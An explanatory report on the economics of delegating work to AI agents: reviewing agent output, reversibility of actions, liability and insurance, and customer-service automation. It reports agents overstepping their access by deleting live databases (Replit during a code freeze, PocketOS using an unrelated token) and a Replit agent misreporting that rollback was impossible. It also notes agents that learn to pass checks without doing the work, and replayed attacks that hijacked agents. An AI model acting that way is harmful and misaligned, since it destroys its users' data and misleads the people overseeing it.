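The supply of reviewers could shrink too. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9%. Catalini and colleagues warn that people learn to judge work by doing it, so a company that automates junior jobs may later run short of experts. In the simplest version of their model, halving practice eventually halves experience, which doubles the cost of each check. They suggest simulated practice as a substitute, but a simulation can teach only what its designers have built into it.

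### AI reviewers

An obvious response is to have agents check other agents, since AI reviewers don't tire and a company can add as many as it will pay for. Anthropic's staff already do this. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news account of the study, lists writing test cases and inspecting code among the agents' main jobs in software.

Catalini and colleagues warn that this can create false confidence, because a reviewer built on the same model or similar training data may share the blind spots of the agent that did the work. Suppose an agent makes errors in 10% of its tasks and a reviewer catches 90% of them. Errors remain in 1% of tasks, and a second, independent reviewer would reduce this to 0.1%. But if half the errors come from a misunderstanding that every reviewer shares, no reviewer will catch that half. One reviewer then leaves errors in 5.5% of tasks, and a second adds cost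 and reassurance but reduces this only to 5.05%.

The economic model assumes that shared blind spots are serious but does not measure them. The available experiments give mixed evidence. Claude Code's automated check caught far more planted dangerous commands than human testers did, but an outside vendor planted those commands, so the result is weak evidence about mistakes that the coding model itself would make and the checking model would accept as plausible. Cho and Sun's tests are less encouraging, because the same verifier accepted some wrong answers five times in a row.

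AI reviewers also have to evaluate agents that have learned to pass checks without doing the intended work, and these agents can more easily get past a predictable reviewer. Organizations can reduce these risks by using a different model as the reviewer and having people grade a random sample of the work it approves.

The information a reviewing agent can see may matter as much as the model it uses. Han shows mathematically that when agents work in a chain, a later agent cannot recover information that an earlier one left out, unless it has another source. If a refund agent's summary gives the wrong delivery date, a second agent that reads only the summary will approve the refund, however capable it is, but one that looks up the carrier's delivery record can catch the mistake.

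## Undoing mistakes: why reversible tasks go early

An organization that can't check everything an agent does may still let it work alone if mistakes are easy to undo. In the cost formula, such tasks have a low repair cost *R* and often a low loss *L*.

Reversibility can mean undoing a single action, such as restoring an order record that the agent deleted, or withdrawing the agent from the job and giving the work back to a person. The online shop could switch off its refund agent in a minute but might never recover the money it had wrongly paid out. Or it could be able to undo everything the agent does but still depend on it, because the clerks who used to handle refunds have left.

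### How software teams undo a change

Software teams developed most of the methods for undoing a single action, to protect themselves from their own mistakes. Suppose again that a coding agent changes the date rule in the shop's refund software. The shop keeps its code in a version control system, most likely Git, which records every saved change (a "commit") and what the code looked like before. The agent works on a separate branch, and the change doesn't affect customers until someone merges it into the main version. If the work is poor, a programmer can delete the branch.

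The new code then goes to a test copy of the shop, with invented customers and no connection to a bank, so no money moves even if the code refunds everyone twice. Next, the shop begins a staged release, sending a small share of real cases, say 5%, through the new version. At 500 refunds a day, that is about 25 refunds on the first day, so a mistake costs a twentieth as much as it would in a full release. If the number of refunds jumps, the team rolls back by returning all customers to the old version, which can take only minutes.

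Rolling back the code doesn't repair any data that the faulty version changed. For that, the shop needs backups, ideally with a log of later changes so it can restore the database to the minute before the error. Replit, whose AI agent builds apps from plain-language requests, offers both kinds of recovery. According to its help page *Data recovery*, users can return a test database to a saved checkpoint and a live one to an earlier point in time, up to seven days back on one plan.

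Restoring an earlier state can also destroy good work done since. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this in *Can You Undo It?* with files that an agent had edited and someone else had then changed. Restoring the saved copy erased the second person's work every time. A more careful method that merges the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in different paragraphs. When both were on the same line, the method left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

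Git had a similar problem. After a colleague added a commit on top of the agent's, the usual undo command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. Waghmare and Sufi chose a small number of cases to test for such failures, so their results don't show how often undoing goes wrong, but they suggest that a mistake becomes harder to undo the longer other people build on it.

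### Emails, payments and disclosed records

Rolling back the refund software does not recover the refunds it paid. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have saved that state in full, the agent or its user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change.

A sent email fails the last condition, since the recipient may have read it. A cleared payment fails the second, because the money is in someone else's account and the shop needs the bank or the recipient to help get it back. If a hospital's agent sends a patient's record to the wrong person, the hospital cannot make the record private again, even though it still has a perfect copy.

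Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest how much permission an agent should have for each. The examples from the shop are invented.

| Class | Meaning | Example from the shop | Suggested permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | Looking up the kettle order | Act alone |
| Restorable | Meets all three conditions | Editing an unpublished draft of the returns policy | Act, then notify |
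| Compensable | A further step gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ordering stock that the supplier will take back for $10 | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Paying the wrong supplier | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Emailing a customer's address to a stranger | Never act alone |

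They applied the scheme to 536 tools that agents can use, and rated 62% as having no effect and 21% as irreversible. These ratings are drafts made with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample of 148, also with AI assistance, and agreed with 75 of the draft ratings but rated 67 tools more severely. The disagreements were partly about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change. Two companies could therefore easily disagree about whether the same action is reversible.

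Few agents come with a way to undo their actions outside their own records. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep a memory between tasks, calls rollback the rarest capability and finds that undoing outside effects, such as payments, is rarer still. Suppose the refund agent's memory contains an outdated rule that allows refunds for sixty days. The shop can correct the rule in seconds, but to repair the damage it must find every refund that relied on the rule. It can do that only if the agent recorded which rule it used for each refund.

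### Anthropic's 0.8% estimate

In its study of API customers, Anthropic found that only 0.8% of tool calls, about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is weak evidence that organizations hand over reversible work first, because Claude classified the calls one at a time and could not tell live actions from simulated ones.

Even if only a small share of calls are irreversible, a large share of jobs can also include one. The kettle refund takes four calls, and only one moves money, but that call makes every completed refund hard to undo. If irreversible calls were spread evenly at 0.8%, a software repair of 60 calls would have a 38% chance of including at least one. They are surely not spread evenly, so the true share of jobs that include one is unknown.

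Judging each call separately also misses the harm that calls can do in combination. Deleting a live database or its old backup might look reversible because the other copy remains, but an agent that deletes both destroys the data. Harm can also build up slowly. If an agent enters ten wrong delivery addresses a day, the shop can correct any of them in seconds, but after a month it may have sent 300 parcels to the wrong places.

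Waghmare and Sufi found a related problem when they replayed recorded tests in which attackers tried to hijack agents. In 29 of the successful attacks, they could identify the action that served the attacker. Requiring approval whenever an agent changes something would have stopped 18 of these actions. A rule also based on what the agent has already read would have stopped all 29. Stopping the other 11 depended on treating a request for a web page as a possible leak, even though it looks like reading, because the address can carry private information to whoever runs the site.

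Even a perfect count would not show why the share is low. Organizations may be keeping irreversible actions away from agents, or most steps in any job may be reading and drafting, just as a human clerk looks up many records for each payment. Without a similar count for employees, no one can say whether agents do unusually reversible work.

### Withdrawing an agent from a job

Being able to withdraw an agent has what economists call option value, the worth of keeping a choice open. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if left alone. Development is permanent, but a society that waits can still develop later. Arrow and Fisher showed that this is a reason to develop less now, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. Avinash Dixit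 and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that makes an investment it can't recover gives up the chance to wait for better information, and should count that lost chance as part of the investment's cost.

Suppose a company is considering using an agent for five months. The agent is equally likely to gain the company 10 a month or lose it 20 a month, and the company will know which after the first month. If the company can't withdraw the agent, it has an even chance of gaining 50 or losing 100, so the trial is worth −25 on average. If it can withdraw the agent after one month, it has an even chance of gaining 50 or losing 20, so the trial is worth 15 on average. The option to withdraw is therefore worth 40, even though the agent is the same in both cases.

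The trial loses value the longer the company takes to discover that the agent is failing. If it withdraws a bad agent after *n* months, the trial is worth:

½ × 50 − ½ × 20*n* = 25 − 10*n*

This is positive only if the company withdraws a bad agent within two and a half months. It would discover a faulty coding agent well before then, but it might need a year to discover that a recruitment agent picks poor managers. The option to withdraw is therefore worth most when the work is also easy to check. If withdrawal itself costs 30, perhaps because the company has to rehire staff, the one-month trial is worth nothing on average.

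Option value can also be a reason to wait. Suppose the company could learn everything it needed by watching a competitor for a month. It would then have an even chance of gaining 10 in each of the remaining four months, and would lose nothing if the agent proved unsuitable. Waiting would be worth 20, more than the trial. But a company often has to use an agent to learn how well it handles the company's records and customers, and in that case a trial it can easily stop is the better choice.

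Withdrawing an agent from programming work is often easy because the programmers who review its code can still write code themselves. It should be harder where a company has stopped hiring people to do the job. VentureBeat's August survey suggests that some companies may narrow agents' permissions after disappointing results.

### Coding agents that deleted live data

Several coding agents have deleted live data or contributed to outages, even though software work is generally easy to undo. In these cases, the usual protections were missing or the agent could get around them.

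In the best-known early case, in July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building with it, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes (Fortune, 2025). The deletion removed records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to live data because the test database and the live one were the same. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that rollback was impossible, but he recovered the data. Replit responded by giving each app separate test and live databases, restricting the agent to the test one by default, and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

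In February 2026, an agent deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online school for data skills. Alexey Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform relies on a file listing what already exists. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so the agent created duplicates of things he already had. He asked it to delete the duplicates and gave it an archive from the old computer for comparison. The agent loaded the old file and ran a command to destroy everything listed in it, including the real platform.

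The platform held two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups disappeared with it. Grigorev upgraded his support plan for a faster response, which added about 10% to his cloud costs. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it after 24 hours. He then set up separate backups, switched on protection against deletion and had a program restore a backup every night to check that it worked. The agent no longer runs Terraform commands, and he carries out every deletion himself.

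Two months later, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database in nine seconds. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the test environment when it ran into a problem with a login credential. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token (a kind of password for programs) that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed deletions. The volume held the live data, and the backups stored with it seemed to be gone as well.

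PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. On the Saturday, customers arrived at rental companies that could not find their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway, which hosted the database, later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab's post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. But recovering the data could not undo the disruption to the rental companies and their customers that Saturday.

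Railway already gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but when a program sent the same request directly, Railway deleted the volume at once. On May 1, Railway (2026) announced that the 48-hour delay now applied to both kinds of request. Abdelwahab adds that the company delayed the deletion of backups. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that the website did not make the choice clear.

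Amazon disputes how much an agent contributed to an outage in December 2025. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change an AWS system, according to GeekWire. Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon blames a person who set up access incorrectly and says the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one region. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer's account had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorization by default. Both accounts involve permissions that were too broad, so the dispute is mostly about blame. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems.

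An agent may contribute to harm even without permission to change anything. After outages on its shopping site in early 2026, Amazon said publicly that only one incident involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal page. Fortune (2026) notes that internal documents obtained by CNBC give a different account. If Amazon's account is right, the agent contributed to an outage only by giving advice that an engineer acted on.

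Similar accidents happen to files other than code. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) identifies the show as a Swedish reality competition. In November, Claude deleted law professor William Baude's syllabus and a year of his lecture notes while renumbering pages. Baude recovered them because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026).

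*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. The count does not give an accident rate, because it leaves out the tasks agents completed safely. It also does not show whether agents delete live data more often than people do.

### Making a task easier to undo

In these cases, how the organization had arranged access mattered more than the type of work. Deleting a volume at Railway could be undone if it was done through the website but not if it was done through a direct request, until the company added a delay. Software teams had often paid for separate test copies and backups before agents arrived, but a team without them may be no better protected than a payments department. Protection can cost little. Grigorev had put a new website on the same set-up as the course platform, against Claude's advice, to save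 perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

A company can use the same methods to hand over a task earlier than it otherwise would. Under the earlier rule, the $12 check on the invented payment agent pays for itself only on payments above about $1,300. Suppose the company holds every payment for a day and compares it overnight with the supplier's records, which catches 80% of any remaining errors at the same repair cost. The check then pays for itself only on payments above about $6,300. The company could let the agent make payments between those two amounts without a person's approval, if the agent is equally accurate at every size and holding payments costs little.

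A spending cap limits the total loss without making any single payment reversible. If the agent starts sending $50,000 payments to the wrong account, a cap of $100,000 a day stops it after two payments instead of the 20 in the earlier example. The budgets that Waghmare and Sufi suggest for compensable actions serve a similar purpose.

These protections work only if the agent can't remove them. PocketOS had stored its backups with the data they were meant to protect, and Grigorev notes that someone can still switch off his deletion protection with a command. Crane argues that written instructions are not enough, and that the systems an agent uses should require a confirmation the agent cannot supply itself. Having 48 hours to reverse a deletion also helps only if someone notices the mistake in that time.

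Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, a company that adds safeguards may move many actions into a more reversible class. The main exception is disclosing information to outsiders, which safeguards can never move into a more reversible class. A hospital can hold an agent's outgoing messages for an hour so that a nurse has time to stop a wrong one, but once a message is sent, the hospital can only ask the recipient to delete the record.

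## Who answers for the damage: liability, regulation and insurance

However many checks and backups a company adds, some errors will get through, and someone has to pay for them. The cost formula has so far assumed that the company bears the whole loss *L* from an error nobody catches. In practice, the law and the company's contracts may leave part of it with a customer, a supplier or the AI vendor, and may add a fine. If the company pays a share *s* of the loss plus a penalty *P*, checking an agent's work pays for itself when:

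*V* < *eq*(*sL* + *P* − *R*)

In the earlier refund example, a $2 check saved money on refunds above about $50. If the kettle's manufacturer reimbursed the shop for half of every wrong refund, that threshold would double to about $100, and the shop would let its agent pay larger refunds without a check. A penalty has the opposite effect, and a fine of about $4,700 per uncaught error, applied only to agents, would erase the agent's small cost advantage in the hypothetical large-payment example. The law can also require a person to take part in a decision, however much an agent would save.

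### An airline pays for its chatbot's mistake

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if they had already flown. But the airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

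The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers found the airline responsible for what the chatbot told customers because the chatbot was part of its website. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

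The ruling rests on negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, so a company that tested its chatbot thoroughly might avoid paying for a rare mistake. The case gives little guidance on how much testing is enough, because Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked. Business Law Today also notes that the ruling did not come from a court. The chatbot was not an agent in the sense used here, because it only gave information. Still, it would be odd to hold a company liable for a program that describes its refund policy but not for one that pays the refunds.

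California has written a similar principle into law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, such as arguing that the AI did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it.

Neither the tribunal nor AB 316 treats a machine's error more harshly than an employee's. Air Canada would probably have lost if an employee had given Moffatt the same advice. But a chatbot can repeat one wrong answer to every customer who asks. If 1,000 travellers had relied on that answer and lost as much as Moffatt, the airline would have owed about C$650,000.

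### Suing the vendor of a hiring tool

Employers often screen job applicants with software bought from another company. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued one such supplier, Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him.

The court dismissed the first version of the suit in January 2024 because Mobley had not sufficiently alleged that Workday was an employment agency, according to Law and the Workplace (2024). He then argued that Workday was the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. The court let that claim go ahead in July 2024, finding it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage". Judge Rita Lin also held, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, that Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday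 intended employers to use its tools to discriminate.

That ruling only allowed the case to continue, but its reasoning suggests that a vendor's legal risk grows with the autonomy its customers give the software. A recruiter who uses a tool to search applications still makes the rejections herself, while a tool that rejects people automatically has taken over the employer's function. Vendors may therefore have their own reason to keep a recruiter involved.

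The case is still undecided. In June 2026 the judge let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two motions that Workday filed on November 10. In one, Workday opposes class actions that it says could cover millions of applicants. In the other, it asks the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined an age discrimination claim, which would leave them to sue individually. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

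Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the applicants challenge. It argues that each customer chooses which features to switch on, that recruiters decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people in the age group. Applicants reported rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature, but also from nearly 500 that had not.

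That last comparison is weak evidence that the tools are fair. Most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway, and a biased tool could change who gets rejected without changing what rejected applicants experience. A better test would compare rejection rates by age at the two groups of employers, but Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include age.

Some states are making employers' own responsibility more explicit. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since October 1, 2026, a Connecticut law, SB 5, has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. An employer in Connecticut could be liable for a tool's decisions even if the tool's vendor is liable too.

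### Decisions that need a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a job can qualify. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can demand that a human review the decision.

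A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's highest court made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By contrast, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more decisions without human involvement, as long as people can challenge them, but keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

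The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to what people use them for. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruiting staff, assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. It does not include fixing software, refunding customers or paying suppliers. The Act exempts narrow procedural or preparatory tasks from the high-risk rules, unless the system profiles people. An agent that schedules job interviews could therefore avoid those rules, but one that ranks applicants could not.

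The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. The organization using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. But the Act doesn't generally require these people to approve each decision before it takes effect, so some organizations may be able to comply with looser oversight than a human in the loop. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

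The EU passed the Act in 2024 and set most of these duties to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards were late. Under the proposal, the duties for listed uses such as hiring would start no later than December 2027.

A few rules apply only to machines. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also tell candidates about the tool. Mills puts the maximum civil penalty at $1,500 per violation per day. Employers don't need to commission an audit of a recruiter who reads applications unaided, though she may be just as biased.

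### Banks

Bank supervisors have so far relied heavily on rules that predate agents. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. Under existing rules, named senior managers are responsible for particular parts of a bank, and regulators can fine or ban them if they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. A manager who lets an agent approve loans may therefore risk her own career, while the bank keeps most of the savings.

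US supervisors told banks in 2023 that using an outside supplier does not reduce their responsibility for the work. American lenders must also tell rejected applicants the specific main reasons, which is one source of the limit on autonomy that Han predicts for finance. Singapore's central bank went further in November 2025, when it proposed guidelines on managing AI risk that explicitly cover AI agents.

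These rules allow banks to use agents, which helps explain why most financial firms in one survey reported giving them some autonomy. They require a bank to know what its agents are doing and to have someone accountable for it. Compliance is fairly cheap for an agent that sorts internal documents and much more expensive for one that decides who gets a mortgage.

### What vendors and insurers will pay

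A company that has to compensate a customer can usually recover little of the money from the vendor whose model made the mistake. Standard business terms typically limit the vendor's total liability to roughly what the company paid it in the previous year, and make the company responsible for checking the output. If a company pays $40,000 a year for a model and loses $1 million because of an agent built on it, a cap of one year's fees would let it recover at most 4% of its loss. Vendors often agree to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but that is little help with other errors, such as an agent paying the wrong supplier.

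Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms. A small shop usually has to accept the vendor's terms, although it is less able to absorb a large loss.

These caps bind only the companies that agree to them. Someone who applies for a job at a Workday customer is not a party to that customer's contract with Workday, so a cap in the contract would not limit her claim against Workday. If courts hold vendors liable as employers' agents, vendors may have to pay for harm that their contracts had assigned to customers. They could then raise prices, forbid riskier uses, or ask customers to reimburse them.

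Insurance lets a company replace a small chance of a large loss with a regular premium. This matters most for tasks such as large payments, where an agent could lose a lot at once. However, some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, has offered optional general liability clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. General liability policies mainly cover injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation. A discriminatory rejection or a misdirected payment would normally fall under other kinds of insurance, whose wording a company has to check separately.

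Other insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI errors. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London insurance market that covers companies' losses from AI tools that underperform, including the cost of legal claims. It pays out only if the tool performs worse than the insurer first expected.

To set such a benchmark, an insurer has to measure how well the tool performs. Someone can grade a sample of an agent's answers about a refund policy in a day, but it is much harder to measure how well an agent chooses managers. Insurance may therefore be easier to buy for tasks that companies can already check than for those where they most need it.

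### Does liability hold companies back?

Much of the argument that liability affects which tasks organizations hand to agents rests on inference. The uses that the law singles out, such as hiring and lending, are largely the ones where agents seem to have the least autonomy. But these decisions are also hard to check and undo, so companies might leave them to people even if nobody could sue.

Surveys do little to separate these explanations, because the worries about reliability, accuracy and security that builders and developers reported could all include a fear of lawsuits. An executive who calls an agent "unreliable" may mean that it makes too many mistakes, or that the company would have to pay for them.

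According to the Workday filings, 112 of the roughly 600 employers in Workday's comparison, or a little under a fifth, had enabled at least one of the disputed features. Legal risk did not deter every employer. Those that hadn't enabled any may have feared lawsuits or had too few applicants to need the features. The figures don't show why, or whether any employer changed its mind after Mobley sued.

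Connecticut's new law offers a better test, because researchers could compare how employers there and in neighbouring states used hiring tools before and after October 2026. A drop in use only in Connecticut would suggest that liability matters. No change would be harder to interpret, because employers were already subject to discrimination law and many may have assumed they couldn't blame the software. National employers might also adopt the same policy everywhere, which would hide the law's effect.

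The evidence is stronger that laws with specific requirements affect how companies use AI. An employer that follows New York's rules has to commission an audit, and a European lender has to let some customers ask for human review. These duties change the cost and procedure of using AI, though their effect on the number of agents is unknown.

### Harms that companies don't pay for

If liability makes companies careful, it does so only for harm they expect to pay for. When the refund agent wrongly pays out $60, the shop loses the money and the error may show up in its books. If the agent wrongly refuses a $60 refund, the customer bears the loss and the shop keeps the money unless she complains. Few customers would go to as much trouble over $60 as Moffatt, who kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and waited 15 months for C$650.88.

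Suppose only one in 50 customers wrongly refused a $60 refund gets her money back. Each mistake then costs the shop an average of $1.20, leaving aside any damage to its reputation. Spending $5 to prevent a mistake would be well worth it for customers but not for the shop. The shop might therefore give its agent much more freedom to refuse refunds than to pay them. This could happen without any bad intent if the shop set a dollar limit on the refunds its agent can pay but not on those it can refuse.

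When the victims cannot tell what happened, the gap can be even larger. If a hiring agent wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants and each loses $2,000, the total harm is $2 million. But if only 10 of them can prove their cases, the employer pays $20,000. An audit that cost $100,000 and prevented half of these rejections would spare applicants $1 million in harm but save the employer only $10,000, so the employer would have no financial reason to commission it.

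The same problem leads Catalini and colleagues to expect companies to deploy agents whose work they cannot afford to check. Some tasks could therefore go to agents early because mistakes are hard to trace, even though this also makes the work hard to supervise. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so a small firm may ignore any potential damage beyond that amount.

Lawmakers and courts can close some of these gaps. If only one victim in 50 recovers her loss, making the shop pay 50 times the loss in each successful claim, or $3,000 for the kettle, would restore its incentive to be careful. But courts rarely know how many victims never come forward, and such large awards can look unfair in an individual case. Group lawsuits address the problem more directly because people can share the cost of proving small claims. If half of the 1,000 rejected applicants could recover their losses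 through a group lawsuit, the $100,000 audit would save the employer $500,000. Whether Workday's accusers may sue together therefore matters for other companies too. For firms too small to pay for a disaster, governments could require insurance, as many do for drivers.

The EU has extended product liability to AI but withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and renewed calls for legislation. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and people harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. It covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. It does not cover a wrongly refused refund or job, or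 a company's own loss from a faulty agent.

In the United States, proposals have focused on the companies that develop AI models. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer followed with a broader proposal, the SAFE AI Act, releasing an outline in November and draft text on December 2. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

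Such a rule could increase or decrease delegation. A company that uses agents might supervise them less if it expected the developer to pay for their mistakes. But developers would have more reason to prevent those mistakes, and could charge more for risky uses or prohibit them. Much would depend on what counts as "unintended". If the shop's own instructions caused its agent to refuse valid refunds, the developer could argue, much as Workday does, that the shop had configured the software.

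Liability to third parties would also do little for victims who never discover what harmed them. The draft's other powers may matter more in those cases. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes civil penalties for violations and incident reporting by frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. A regulator can impose a penalty without waiting for a victim to trace the harm and sue. But the proposal is aimed at those models, so it would not necessarily cover a simple ranking tool that rejects thousands of applicants.

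The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican among its three sponsors. Hashim and colleagues note that the government would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt dangerous models, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if the draft became law in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028.

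## Cases the four forces explain badly

Cost, ease of checking, ease of undoing and liability together suggest that companies should first hand over expensive work whose errors they can catch and reverse before anyone outside notices. Customer service and securities trading fit that description poorly, yet companies automated both early. Office clerks' work looks easier to hand over completely than programming, but programming dominates the usage logs.

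### Why customer service went early

An AI support agent's wrong answer reaches the customer at once, and the person it replaces is not expensive. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a call costs $2 to $10 when a person handles it and pennies when an AI agent does. The saving per call is small, but some large American companies employ more than 30,000 call-centre workers, so they would recover their set-up costs quickly.

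Mistakes also usually cost little. Suppose a person costs $5 per enquiry, an agent costs $0.10, nobody checks the replies, and the agent makes five more mistakes per hundred enquiries than the person would. The agent saves $4.90 per enquiry, so it is worth using unless the average mistake costs more than $98. Telling someone the wrong delivery date rarely costs that much. Customers may also bear much of the loss, and few will pursue it as far as the airline passenger did.

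A company can tell roughly how well an agent is doing without reading every reply. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, compared its support chatbot with people on customer satisfaction and on how often customers came back with the same problem. According to CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, the company wanted the chatbot to make fewer and less severe mistakes than people. Such averages are easy to collect, but they don't show which customers got wrong answers. A customer who believes a false answer may rate it highly, and one who gives up won't contact the company again.

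Outsourcing had also prepared the work for automation, because a company that buys support from a supplier has to describe the job, agree a price and decide how to measure results. According to the LessWrong essay, many call-centre employees do little except log on and answer calls or chats. An agent can take the simple requests and pass the rest to people.

Klarna's human support agents worked for outside suppliers, so the company could buy fewer of their hours without dismissing its own staff. It could also buy more hours if the chatbot performed poorly, which made the chatbot relatively easy to withdraw.

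This fits the four forces better than the domain's name suggests. High volume lowers the set-up cost per request, low stakes limit the loss from each mistake, and handovers leave difficult cases to people. The account still needs amending, because a company can sometimes get by with checking the average result instead of each piece of work.

### Klarna brings some people back

Klarna first gave its human agents an AI assistant, then in 2024 let a chatbot answer customers directly. Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the chatbot handled two-thirds of customer service chats and did the work of about 700 full-time agents. Klarna had needed about 3,000 agents on average and now needed a little over 2,000. It expected to save $40 million that year, and later reported a 2024 saving of $39 million in its filing to go public, according to The Information.

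In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that the return to human staff began with just two freelance agents, who chose their own hours under an "Uber type of setup". Klarna was still not replacing most employees who left, and a spokesperson called it "very much still AI-first". PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* adds that the company hoped the scheme would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced agents, which means that most of the new agents would take over work from other people rather than from the chatbot.

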